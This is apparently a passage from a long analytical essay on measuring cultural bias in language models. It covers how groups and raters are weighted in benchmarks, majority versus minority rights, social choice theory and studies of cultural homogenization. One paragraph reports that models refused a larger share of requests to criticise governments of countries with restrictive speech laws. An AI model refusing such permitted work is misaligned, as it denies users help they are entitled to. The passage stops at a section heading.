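The evidence doesn't support one rule for all of a model's writing. Differences in tone, such as the extra warmth in Hindi, are the easiest to defend, and the best way to judge them is to ask users. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know what variation users in different languages want. Researchers could show Hindi speakers a warm and a blunt version of the same feedback, without saying which the model normally gives, and record which they prefer and which they find more useful. If Hindi speakers preferred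 the blunt version, the warmth would be hard to justify as adaptation.

A preference for gentler feedback doesn't justify leaving out content, though. To check for missing content, researchers could put ten deliberate mistakes into a business plan, translate the plan into 20 languages and count how many mistakes the model points out in each. If it points out eight in both Hindi and Russian, the responses differ only in tone, but if it points out eight in Russian and four in Hindi, Hindi speakers are getting worse information.

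A model's factual answers should be equally accurate in every language, so factual differences between languages are part of the same problem as accuracy gaps on knowledge tests. The same standard can apply to disputed territory if the test checks whether the model states, in every language, who controls the territory, who claims it and on what grounds, since there is no agreed owner to report. For questions such as "What is your country's dialling code?", the model should name the country it assumes or ask which one the user means.

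Moral judgments are harder, because neither accuracy nor popularity settles them. Even if most users in a country wanted a chatbot to tell a daughter that she must accept the husband her parents chose, that wouldn't show that the chatbot should. Somebody has to list the commitments that hold in every language and argue for each one. The list might say that an adult may refuse a marriage, or that a model will help citizens criticise their rulers. Models already refuse some requests for such criticism. Osmonbekov reports that in tests Meta's Oversight Board ran from Australia, ten models refused 34% of requests concerning countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% for freer countries.

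Once such a list exists, testers can give a model the same dilemma in every language and count how often its verdict changes on a listed commitment. They should also reword the dilemma within one language, because a model whose verdict changes in 6% of rewordings will change it in some translations for reasons unrelated to culture. On matters outside the list, a model could give different advice in different places, ideally based on what the user has said about the family's situation, not on the language. A daughter in Lahore who wants to refuse a marriage may need advice about which relative to approach first, while a daughter in Oslo may not. The model can advise them differently without changing its position on whether they may refuse.

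## Whose answers are the standard, and how much does each culture count?

The designers of a test that compares a model's advice with "Pakistani values" have to decide which Pakistanis set the standard. If a daughter in Lahore refuses a marriage her parents arranged, the standard could come from her, her parents or some mixture of the two. If the test also covers other countries, the designers have to decide how much Pakistan counts towards the overall score. These choices can determine whether a model passes, yet designers often make them without discussing them.

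### One set of scores, several verdicts

In an invented example, a model scores 0.90 for group A, 0.80 for group B and 0.60 for group C, and the pass mark is 0.75.

| How the groups count | Calculation | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.60) / 3 | 0.77 | Pass |
| By population (10%, 30%, 60%) | 0.09 + 0.24 + 0.36 | 0.69 | Fail |
| By number of users (50%, 30%, 20%) | 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.12 | 0.81 | Pass |
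| By the worst group alone | 0.60 | 0.60 | Fail |

Each rule has a reasonable defence. Equal weights let small cultures affect the score noticeably, and population weights give every person the same influence. The worst-group rule stops a developer from making up for bad answers in C with even better ones in A. User weights reflect how many people the model's mistakes affect today, but they reward a developer for driving away people the model serves badly. If half of C's users stopped using the model, its user-weighted score would rise from 0.81 to 0.83 even though its answers stayed the same.

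Researchers often weight countries equally by default. Zhang and colleagues evaluated their models on 80 respondents from each of 14 countries. A plain average therefore gives Cyprus the same weight as China, so one Cypriot counts as much as a thousand or more Chinese people.

There are also rules between the plain average and the worst-group rule. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a roadmap for making AI systems serve people with different values, use a formula from welfare economics. They apply it to a jury of individual raters, but it works for groups too:

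w = [(1/n) × Σ s^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here s is each group's score, n is the number of groups, and α is how much the designer dislikes inequality. At α = 0 the formula gives the plain average, 0.767. At α = 1 the geometric mean replaces the formula, and the example scores 0.756 and still passes. At α = 2 it scores 0.745 and fails, and as α grows the result approaches C's score of 0.60. A designer can't determine from test results whether α should be 1 or 2, because that depends on how much a gain for A should offset a loss for C.

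### Merging and splitting groups

Suppose countries A, B and C have 10, 30 and 60 million people, and the designers weight all groups equally. The verdict then depends on what they count as a group. If they merge two countries into one group, the group's score is the average over everyone in both.

| Grouping | Scores | Average | Verdict | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three countries | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.77 | Pass | 0.60 |
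| A and B merged into one civilization | 0.83, 0.60 | 0.71 | Fail | 0.60 |
| B and C merged into one civilization | 0.90, 0.67 | 0.78 | Pass | 0.67 |
| A split into three similar regions | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.82 | Pass | 0.60 |
| B split into younger people (two thirds) and older people | 0.90, 0.95, 0.50, 0.60 | 0.74 | Fail | 0.50 |
| C split into a religious majority (80%) and a minority | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.20 | 0.65 | Fail | 0.20 |

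The model treats every person the same way in all six rows. A developer who wanted the model to pass could argue for recognising A's regions, and a critic who wanted it to fail could point to C's religious minority. Both arguments would be reasonable, since the regions and the minority may differ in culture.

Population weights give 0.69 in every row, but merging groups can still change which answers count as correct. If the test treats the most common answer in a group as the standard, merging B and C can make the majority answer among C's 60 million people the standard for B's 30 million too. The model then loses points for telling people in B what most of them believe. Population weights also hide the minority in C, who make up 12% of all the people in the example and get wrong answers four times out of five.

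### Who speaks for a group

After designers choose the groups, they need to decide whose answers will represent each one. *Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment* (Wu, Chin and colleagues, 2025) examined 105 benchmarks to see whose views they count. A majority-focused benchmark scores a model against a group's dominant pattern, while a diversity-aware one also counts subcultures and minority views. On food in Singapore, the first kind could concentrate on Chinese dishes, and the second would include Malay and Indian cooking and the need for halal and vegetarian meals.

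Wu and colleagues classified 102 of the benchmarks as majority-focused and only three as diversity-aware: GlobalOpinionQA, WorldValuesBench and KorNAT. All three deal with values, and no benchmark on food, clothing or kinship allowed for differences within a group. Benchmarks defined groups by region (80) or language (61) far more often than by age (9), religion (8) or ethnicity (7). The 80 that used region are 76% of the 105 benchmarks. The paper gives this figure as 37.9%, which is actually region's share of all the labels.

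The split of 102 to 3 probably exaggerates the problem. Wu and colleagues mostly classified benchmarks by scoring method, calling those that count correct answers majority-focused and those that compare distributions of answers diversity-aware. BLEnD counts as majority-focused, even though it accepts an answer that only one of five local people gave. But the benchmarks do have gaps. In an exercise run by Singapore's media regulator and the organisation Humane Intelligence, 362 experts from nine Asian countries found 3,222 cases of cultural bias in four models. One model claimed that Singapore's ethnic districts, such as Little India, had higher crime rates. Only six of the 105 benchmarks covered Singapore, and none of them tested for bias by ethnicity, gender or class.

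A test can cover many places but depend on very few people. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung (2026) audited SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, and found that about 117 of them (2.7%) came from one rater's interest in when places in Colombia were founded. Counting questions by region would therefore overstate how well SimpleQA covers Latin America. For CCD-Bench, the set of dilemmas with ten answers each, Rahman and Salam relied on five reviewers and one meta-reviewer to confirm that people in each of ten cultural clusters would find their cluster's answer reasonable. There were fewer reviewers than clusters, so some had to judge for cultures other than their own.

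### What only one culture finds unsafe

The choice of raters also matters for the ratings that teach a model which content is harmful. For their 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo searched 1,062 records for datasets of such ratings. They found only eight datasets that reported both where the raters came from and basic demographics like age and gender.

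Saakyan and colleagues grouped the raters' countries by the four quarters of the Inglehart-Welzel map, which has secular versus traditional values on one axis and survival versus self-expression values on the other. They call an item culturally sensitive if exactly one quarter would probably judge it unsafe. One example is a comment asking how many more decades the Catholic Church will need "to wise up". All five raters from the traditional, self-expression quarter called it unsafe, while none of the eight from the secular, self-expression quarter did.

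To allow for small numbers, they start by treating every possible rate of objection as equally likely and then update on the ratings. Five objections out of five give a probability of 1 − 0.5⁶, or 0.98, that a majority of that quarter would object. No objections out of eight give 0.5⁹, or 0.002. The item's score is the probability that one quarter objects and the other doesn't:

0.98 × (1 − 0.002) ≈ 0.98

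An item that scores above 0.5 counts as culturally sensitive. In the four largest datasets that allowed the comparison, between 10.9% and 13.9% of items qualified, and the paper's figure of roughly 10% comes from these results. With a threshold of 0.7, the overall rate falls to about 3%. Part of the difference is probably due to chance, because the method accepts a quarter with only three raters. If two of three object in one quarter and none of three in another, the score is 0.64 and the item qualifies.

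The paper also calls the 10% a false negative rate, the share of unsafe items that a narrow group of raters would miss, but it is a share of all items, including safe ones. What a group misses also depends on who is in it. In D3, the largest dataset, raters drawn only from the secular, self-expression quarter would miss the 359 items that just one of the other quarters flagged, or 8% of all items. Raters drawn only from the traditional, survival quarter would miss 196, or 4%.

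Across all the datasets, slightly over half of the culturally sensitive items worried only raters from the traditional, survival quarter. Another 23% worried only raters from the secular, self-expression quarter, which includes much of the West, so raters from elsewhere would miss some harms that Western raters notice. After Saakyan and colleagues accounted for age, gender and (where reported) ethnicity, the raters' cultural zone explained only another 4.6% of the differences between raters on average. Language models could not stand in for missing raters either, because the four models used to predict each quarter's verdict on D3 did not reliably beat a rule that calls everything unsafe.

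Calling these items errors assumes that one quarter's objection is enough to make something unsafe, which gives every quarter a veto. Another of the paper's examples is a message congratulating Uganda on "fighting back against violent homosexuality". Eleven of 15 raters in the secular, self-expression quarter found it harmful, compared with one of five in the secular, survival quarter. If every quarter has a veto, a filter blocks both this message and the complaint about the Catholic Church. If blocking requires a majority of quarters, both may get through. Anyone who wants to block the message but allow the complaint needs a reason other than the number of quarters that object.

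### When a majority would deny a minority's rights

The same difficulty arises on a much larger scale. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026), a workshop paper against training AI on people's aggregated preferences, collects survey results that most AI companies would not want their models to reflect. Roughly 30% of adults worldwide think that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. Consensual gay sex is a crime in 67 countries, and Kazeev and Phan estimate that well over two billion adults live in countries where most people reject homosexuality. They also cite support for caste segregation in India and, in several Muslim-majority countries, for the death penalty for people who leave Islam.

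Suppose that 80% of people in some country think landlords should be free to turn away gay couples. On the measure that Durmus and colleagues used for GlobalOpinionQA, a model that answers "yes" 80% of the time gets a perfect score of 1, while a model that always answers "no" gets about 0.22. Any pass mark above 0.22 would therefore fail the second model, even though its answers consistently oppose discrimination against a minority.

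A relativist would accept this result, because they hold that a practice is right or wrong only by the standards of the society it belongs to. On this view, a company in California shouldn't correct the morals of a country it isn't accountable to. That is a serious worry, but the gay couple belong to the society too, as do their friends and perhaps their church. Relativism doesn't explain why the standard should come from the whole nation rather than from a city, a generation or a faith, so it assumes the grouping it was supposed to justify.

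Defenders of human rights answer that some protections belong to everyone, however many of their neighbours disagree. Wu and colleagues, for example, warn against legitimising harmful practices "through uncritical cultural relativism". A test designer could then move the landlord question from the survey score to a separate test, where every "yes" counts as a failure. As with the moral commitments that should hold in every language, somebody has to write the list of rights, and if it is too long, the test will count ordinary disagreements about family or modesty as violations.

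Kazeev and Phan try to avoid writing such a list by setting a minimum standard that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. They want a model to be competent, and to pursue competence only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. Above that minimum, it should adapt, both in manners and on trade-offs such as individual freedom against family duty. They concede that their minimum comes from a particular tradition, but argue that it can be checked against something other than opinion. For example, accuracy can be checked against the facts, and competence against results.

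Their minimum settles some cases. The accuracy requirement rules out calling homosexuality an illness, and the competence requirement rules out recommending a punishment that harms children. But the landlord question stays open, because they use "lawfulness" to mean rules that apply predictably to everyone, and a law that lets every landlord turn away gay couples can meet that condition. Anyone who thinks a model should object to such a law has to argue separately for a right to equal treatment.

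Pluralists want a model to make room for several views at once. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways of doing so, which would lead to different answers about the landlord:

- Overton pluralism: the model sets out the whole range of reasonable answers. It explains why some people defend the landlord and others the couple.
- Steerable pluralism: the model answers from whichever perspective the user names, such as that of a conservative believer or a gay-rights lawyer.
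- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as the population does, so four users in five hear that the landlord may refuse.

All three kinds of pluralism still need somebody to set limits. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that distributional pluralism repeats a harmful view in proportion to its popularity. Steerable pluralism requires a decision about which perspectives a model may adopt. Overton pluralism depends on what counts as reasonable, which Sorensen and colleagues define to include any answer that "significant swaths of the population" would agree with, subject to restrictions from above such as safety rules. A view held by an 80% majority easily meets that definition, so whoever writes the restrictions decides whether the landlord's view stays in. This brings back the dispute between relativists and defenders of human rights.

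To test for Overton pluralism, somebody has to draw up the list of views that a good answer should cover, which raises the question of standing again. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking who supplied and validated that list. It also says that coverage alone is a poor measure, since a model can look more pluralistic just by adding views that nobody holds.

### What social choice theory proves

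Social choice theory studies how a group can reach a collective decision from its members' preferences. Its best-known result might seem to show that the search for a fair overall score is hopeless. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no procedure for turning individual rankings into a collective one can satisfy a few conditions that look quite reasonable. With three or more options, the conditions are roughly these:

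1. The procedure works whatever rankings people have.
2. If everybody prefers X to Y, so does the group.
3. The group's choice between X and Y depends only on how people rank those two.
4. No single person always gets their way.

Majority voting among cultures can fail to identify a best model. Suppose three cultures of equal size rank three models from best to worst. Culture A ranks them X, Y, Z, culture B ranks them Y, Z, X, and culture C ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three cultures prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so every model loses to another one.

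Arrow's theorem assumes that people supply only rankings, and that nobody can compare one person's gain with another's loss. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way to avoid its impossibility result is to use richer information. A weighted average of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 uses such information, because it treats the scores as amounts that can be compared across groups. The theorem therefore doesn't show that such averages are impossible or that all weightings are equally arbitrary.

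Using scores this way requires the designers to assume that 0.60 is equally bad for A and for C. The worst-group rule depends on this assumption just as much as an average does, because without it nobody could tell which group is worst off. IndQA doesn't meet the assumption because it has different questions for each language.

A result by Amartya Sen bears more directly on minority rights. The Institute for New Economic Thinking summarises it as a conflict between giving people the final say over some personal matter and always following preferences that everyone shares. A version of Sen's example involves a single copy of a novel that mocks religion. A devout man's first choice is for nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let his secular cousin enjoy it. The cousin's first choice is for the devout man to read it, and the last choice is for nobody to read it.

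If each decides for themselves whether to read the book, the cousin will read it and the man won't, though both would prefer the reverse. A test designer who protects personal choices must therefore sometimes reject an outcome that everybody prefers. Sen's theorem proves that the two principles can conflict, but it doesn't establish which should take priority or which choices are personal enough to protect.

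### A yardstick with a standpoint

Designers also bring a standpoint to a test when they define what it measures. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), which the benchmarking company Vals AI published in October, covers politics rather than everyday culture. It scores Chinese, American and other models from −1 to +1 for "pro-China lean", based on their answers to hundreds of sensitive questions about China in five languages. An answer counts as leaning towards China if it agrees with official positions, if it portrays the government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", or if it favours government authority on principle.

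Taken literally, this definition can count an accurate answer as a lean, because a model that confirms a correct official figure agrees with an official position. Mixed answers score zero, but so would a model that praised the government half the time and condemned it the other half, which means a zero doesn't show that a model is neutral. A researcher in Beijing could define "pro-Western lean" the same way, from the Chinese state's perspective, and might well find it in models that Vals AI places near the middle.

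A model's score also depends on how readers of the study choose to count refusals. They can score a refusal as 0, score it as +1 or leave it out. If a model gives 40 critical answers, 20 favourable ones and 40 refusals, its average score is −0.20, +0.20 or −0.33 respectively. A reader who thinks refusing helps the censors would choose +1, while one who sees it as caution would choose 0.

Ozerov states the test's standpoint openly, and a buyer who shares it can still learn a good deal from the results. The score would mislead only a reader who took it as a measure of distance from the truth. Among the findings, Chinese models sometimes criticised their government sharply, and telling models that they were deployed in the United States generally made them less favourable to China.

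Another option is to draw issues from more than one side. Lim and Röttger (2026) chose 60 political issues from a balance of American and Chinese sources and built 36,000 prompts from them to compare American and Chinese models in both languages. The test can then reveal a model's lean on either country's issues. People in India or Brazil might still object that their disputes are missing and that American and Chinese concerns determined the topics.

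### Asking people what matters to them

Another approach lets the people of each country decide what a test should emphasise. In *Cultural Authenticity*, MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026) used answers to an open question that asked people in nine countries which artifacts, practices or other features of their own culture they considered most important. Gemini labelled the answers with categories such as cuisine, customs and religious rituals. A country's Cultural Importance Vector lists the percentage of its labels that fall in each category. The table shows part of the vector for four of the countries.

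| Category | France | Indonesia | Japan | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and physical spaces | 35.7% | 48.1% | 55.6% | 31.7% |
| Customs | 10.0% | 21.3% | 11.9% | 18.3% |
| Cuisine | 14.3% | 2.3% | 4.7% | 10.8% |
| Values, norms, beliefs and morality | 5.3% | 2.9% | 6.3% | 11.6% |

These shares could replace the hidden weights that most tests give to topics. Suppose a model scores 0.9 on food and 0.5 on customs in every country. Weighting the two topics by their shares in the table gives the model an overall score of 0.74 for France and 0.54 for Indonesia. With a pass mark of 0.7, it would pass for France but fail for Indonesia, because Indonesians care more about customs, where the model does worse.

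MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues compared the vectors with what three models emphasised when asked about each country. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the match was worse for countries culturally further from the United States, while Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such trend. The three models made nearly the same errors, with correlations of about 0.97. The researchers liken the models' picture of culture to a tourist's and conclude that switching models hardly helps.

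The scoring method alone could produce much of that agreement, because it records only whether an answer mentions a category, not how much space the category gets. A long reply that mentions all 11 categories gives each a 9% share, while a person typing a line or two names one or two things. Any three models that write long replies will therefore fall far short of the human figure for architecture and make similar errors. The people surveyed also gave some tourist clichés, such as one French respondent's answer, "baguette, the beret, and snails".

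The large share for architecture may be inflated by the wording of the question, which mentions "artifacts" first and could have led people to think of physical things. The researchers checked 258 answers and found 97% of the labels accurate, but this check couldn't show what people would have said if the question had begun with "values". People also understand the word "culture" differently. In *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026), the larger survey these answers come from, an Indonesian respondent described culture as heritage, while a Nigerian one called it a group's total way of life, including language, dress and food.

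With enough respondents, researchers could calculate separate vectors for religious minorities and older generations. They could also ask which mistakes people would mind most. Someone who names temples as central to their culture may care little if a chatbot gets a temple's age wrong but a great deal if it gives bad advice about a funeral.

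## Do test scores tell us about effects on whole civilizations?

Many people who worry about cultural bias fear that a few models used everywhere will slowly make the world's cultures more alike, on Western terms. That would be a larger harm than bad advice about a funeral, which affects one family. It would count as an effect on a civilization only if a large group's language, values, knowledge or creative work changed, the change lasted, and people's use of models caused it. A fashion for the word "delve" that faded after two years would be too brief to count, and a decline in churchgoing that began in the 1960s would have some other cause.

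Testing a model's outputs doesn't measure its effect on a civilization. That effect depends on how many people use the model, how closely they follow what it writes, whether they keep its habits when they write without it, and whether its text ends up in what other people read and what later models learn from. WorldView-Bench can show that Western references dominate a model's answers, but it doesn't measure any of these factors.

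### How small changes could add up

Suppose that a scale measures how directly people write, and that group A stands at 40 and group B at 60. A tenth of A's writing goes through a model that writes like B, and the model moves that writing a tenth of the way towards B's style. One round of use therefore closes 1% of the gap, from 20 points to 19.8, which few studies could detect. If the changes persist and each later round closes 1% of what remains, the gap after n rounds is

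gap = 20 × 0.99ⁿ

After 50 rounds the gap is about 12 points. Suppose a different model is twice as biased, moving writing a fifth of the way towards B, but only 2% of A's writing goes through it. It closes 0.4% of the gap per round and leaves 16.4 points after 50 rounds. A test of outputs would rank this model as worse, although it changes A's style less than half as much.

The calculation assumes that writers keep each change. If they regain 5% of the lost distance between rounds, perhaps because they talk to their families and read local newspapers, the gap never falls below 16.8. If they regain all of it, the changes don't accumulate. The calculation would also fail if people stopped using the model, or if its developer made it write like A for A's members.

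*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) gives the general mathematics. In its model, each writer moves part of the way towards a target in every round. If everyone has the same target, differences between writers shrink exponentially towards zero, as in the example. If each writer's target mixes the model's style with a style the writer prefers, the differences shrink to a certain level and stay there. With 40% weight on the model's style and 60% on the writer's preferred style, the 20-point gap settles at 12.

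The simulations use synthetic data, so they can't show which case describes real writers. They also hold preferences fixed. That may be reasonable for a novelist of 50, but a child who grows up reading model-written text could come to prefer its style.

### When a model's text returns to its training data

Developers train new models partly on web pages, and earlier models wrote some of those pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a study of more than 5 million pages, found AI-generated text on almost no pages before 2022 but on nearly a quarter by August 2026. The share was higher in English than in other languages. It was lowest among the pages most central to the web's network of links, so a developer who favours central pages would train on less AI-generated text.

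In Thejaswi and colleagues' model, such feedback does not necessarily push cultures together. If developers keep retraining a shared language model on its users' writing, its style drifts to the average of the users' preferred styles, weighted by how much text each group supplies. The table applies this result to groups A and B, with a 40% weight on the language model.

| Text used for retraining | Model ends at | A ends at | B ends at | Gap |
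|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the model stays at 60) | 60 | 48 | 60 | 12 |
| Half from each group | 50 | 44 | 56 | 12 |
| 10% from A, 90% from B | 58 | 47.2 | 59.2 | 12 |

Retraining changes how much each group adjusts its style but not the final gap between them, which stays at 12 only because both groups follow the model equally closely. If both groups supply equal amounts of text, they give up equal amounts of their style. If B supplies nearly all of the text, A makes nearly all of the adjustment. English-speaking countries are in B's position on today's web.

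The calculation also leaves out model collapse, in which a model repeatedly trained on generated text gets worse and loses rare patterns. Expressions from small cultures would probably be among the first to disappear.

### What happens when people write with AI

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and the fourth was an email asking for leave. As they typed, 65 of the 118 people saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, where 1 is the maximum.

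To see which group's writing had shifted, Agarwal and colleagues compared people who had suggestions in one country with people who had none in the other. Suggestions moved Indians' writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to Americans' unaided writing, and Americans' writing 0.12 closer to Indians' unaided writing. They also changed the content: Indians who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi, while those who had suggestions tended to write about family gatherings and happiness.

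The significance test treats 6,960 pairs of texts as separate observations, though they come from only 118 people, so the result is less certain than it looks. In a second analysis, a program guessed each writer's country correctly 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them, so most of the difference between the countries remained. On the emails, though, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, hardly better than the 55% it would get by always guessing "Indian". Emails mention few festivals or dishes, so this drop is evidence that the suggestions changed style as well as subject matter.

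AI drafts can shift people's writing away from Western styles as well as toward them. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), by Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each wrote three emails to a boss in their own language: one without help, one with a direct AI draft and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft. The researchers counted signs of indirectness and politeness, such as apologies. The direct draft lowered the Japanese writers' count by 3.70 per 100 words, and the indirect draft raised the Americans' by 4.90. Drafts in the writers' own cultural style changed their counts by only 0.23 and 0.53.

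More than 85% of the words in an average email came from the draft, so these shifts mostly show that people send what a model gives them. The researchers also picked the drafts that contrasted most. All three models they used wrote more indirectly when prompted in Japanese, so a Japanese employee would ordinarily get a draft closer to local habits.

The email experiment does connect a score for a model's text with an effect on people, because the style of the draft predicted which way the emails moved. But that effect was on the text people were writing at the time. Neither experiment had people who had used AI write again without it, so neither can show whether the writers themselves had changed.

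### Summaries that changed the values of their sources

A model can also alter a culture's existing texts when it passes them on. In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026), Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues describe their 2021 tests of an early version of GPT-3, which OpenAI had not yet trained much to follow instructions. They gave it laws, speeches and philosophical works from several countries and asked for summaries.

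One source was Australia's firearms policy, which treats gun ownership as a privilege that depends on public safety. GPT-3's summary included warnings about confiscation and "the end of the right to self-defense", and a call for Australians to ask their representatives to vote against the bill. GPT-3 also turned a feminist argument by Simone de Beauvoir into dating advice that assumed fixed roles for men and women, and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel into a call for immigration control. It better preserved the values in United Nations and UNESCO documents, perhaps because many countries had already agreed on the wording.

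The study is now mainly of historical interest, since that version of GPT-3 no longer exists. Johnson and colleagues ran each English text only six times and chose examples to illustrate what could happen, so the results don't show how often it happened. They also didn't test any readers, so we don't know whether an Australian who read the summary would have believed it, dismissed it or looked up the law.

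### Signs of change in published text

Tracking what people publish can show changes on a larger scale than experiments can, but the cause is harder to establish. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), for each language, Juzek had GPT-4.1 mini complete up to 100,000 half-sentences from the news and listed the 20 words it overused most compared with the human endings. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became 15.1% more common in news writing on average, while comparison words became 4.5% less common.

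Individual languages differ widely from the averages. Use of the model's overused words rose by 88.9% in Romanian and 70.8% in German, but fell in eight languages, including Persian, Japanese and Korean. The mix of news sources changed over time, which could explain some of these differences. Verbs meaning "emphasize" were among the overused words in 24 languages, so the model overuses words with similar meanings in many languages. Juzek notes that this doesn't mean the languages themselves are becoming more alike.

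Scientific writing offers a more direct test of convergence. Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues examined 5.65 million English-language papers with at least one author in a non-English-speaking country in *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025). They classified papers as AI-assisted if the title or abstract contained words that had at least quadrupled in use since 2021. Relative to 2022 and compared with other papers, these became 0.15% more similar to American papers in 2023 and 0.4% more similar in 2024. The 2024 figure is about a tenth of the standard deviation between papers, so the shift is real but very modest.

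Studies that report homogenization, meaning that texts are becoming more alike, may partly be measuring text length. They usually turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculate how closely two lists match. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same Reddit comments to different lengths and found that average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. On two technical sites in the Stack Exchange network, similarity jumped after ChatGPT's release, but the answers had also grown longer. When Liu and Shu replaced each answer with a random one of about the same length, the jump was at least as large. After accounting for length, they found no homogenization on the technical sites.

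Randomized experiments are less exposed to this problem. Liu and Shu reanalysed an experiment by Doshi and Hauser using three kinds of embedding. With each one, short stories by writers who had seen an AI-generated idea were still more alike than stories by writers who hadn't. Filimonovic and colleagues' study is weaker evidence because it uses a kind of embedding that Liu and Shu consider unsuitable for this purpose, and its main analysis doesn't control for abstract length.

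Similar wording also doesn't have to mean similar ideas. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied code from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. Contestants' code became more alike in its literal wording, but there was no evidence that their ways of solving problems did. Similarly, a manager in Osaka and one in Ohio could send nearly identical emails and still disagree about what an employee owes a boss. The range of ideas may still narrow in other areas, however. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites a study in which researchers who used language models produced more work and were cited more, while science as a whole covered fewer topics.

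### Wider access, older media and resistance

The convergence that worries some people helps others. Filimonovic and colleagues found it strongest in papers whose authors all worked in one country with a language distant from English, and in lower-impact journals, where professional editing is probably scarcer. The tools are also spreading fastest among people who have to write in a foreign language. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) reports that the share of AI-generated sentences in biomedical papers rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in non-English-speaking countries between 2021 and 2024, and from 5.7% to 17.1% in English-speaking ones.

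*Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing* (2025) found that differences in vocabulary and sentence structure between native and non-native authors narrowed after ChatGPT's release, and interpreted this as a sign that language barriers are falling. A biologist in Hanoi whose paper finally gets a fair reading benefits, even if the prose now sounds American.

This evidence is about scientists who write in English, so it doesn't show that models help anyone write in a minority language or keep a local tradition alive. Models plausibly could, since they can translate old texts or help people learn a language their parents never taught them. But every model in the Igbo test did worse in Igbo than in English, so the smallest languages may get the least help. Researchers could check whether people publish more in such languages once a capable model is available, and whether native speakers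 think the new text is good.

Defenders also point out that cinema, television and national schooling made cultures more alike long before chatbots. This is reasonable as history, but the studies discussed here don't measure those influences and language models on a common scale, so they can't show which is larger. In Sakai and colleagues' experiment, Japanese employees still wrote clearly more indirect emails than Americans when neither group had AI, so distinct habits can survive extensive shared media. Without a similar measurement from, say, 1950, nobody can tell how much of the difference has already disappeared.

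There is better evidence that people resist AI suggestions. Of the 139 Americans offered AI drafts in that experiment, 50 declined at least one, compared with 3 of 89 Japanese. Some Americans said their own words felt more genuine. The main analysis left out everyone who declined, so it overstates the average effect of offering people a draft. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, Indians edited suggestions in more of their texts than Americans did, though they also accepted a larger share of the suggestions.

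People who resist AI's influence may remove only the signs of it that they notice. Juzek cites research in which well-known AI words became less common after they drew public attention, while the use of less conspicuous ones kept rising.

### Studies that would connect scores with effects

To find out whether test scores predict lasting effects, researchers could score several models on the usual cultural tests, then randomly assign people in two countries to use one of them for six months. Everyone would write without help at the start, at the end and three months later. If people who had used the models with the most Western scores also wrote in the most Western way on their own, the scores would predict a lasting effect.

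There seems to be no published trial of this kind. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* mentions a study that followed people over time, but that study concerned brain activity and mental effort, not cultural differences. A regulator who justified a pass mark as a way to protect a civilization would therefore have no measured link between test scores and effects on civilizations to rely on.

Researchers can also compare places where people use AI to different degrees. Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023 provided a natural experiment. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that output fell sizably but soon recovered as Italians found ways around the block. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews* (Gu and Spann, 2025) used the same ban to study how many reviews people posted. These studies measured quantity, not style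 or values, and four weeks is a very short time for a culture to change.

*Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) compares users instead of regions. Native and non-native researchers' styles converged only among those who revised their work with GPT. This fits with GPT causing the convergence, but researchers who choose to use it may also be the most eager to sound like native speakers.

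Of the three approaches, only tracking published text has been done on a large scale, and it doesn't connect changes in writing to the test scores of particular models. If schools in neighbouring regions adopted models with different cultural scores, researchers could look for that connection by collecting pupils' handwritten essays each year and checking whether the two regions' essays diverged in the direction the scores predicted.

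## Can a pass mark for cultural bias be justified?

Exam boards set pass marks for pupils, drivers and lawyers, usually without measuring how well a score predicts what the person does afterwards. Specialists in educational testing have argued for decades about how to choose these marks and whether they are defensible. Their methods and disagreements also apply to language models, with some extra difficulties.

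### How examiners choose a mark

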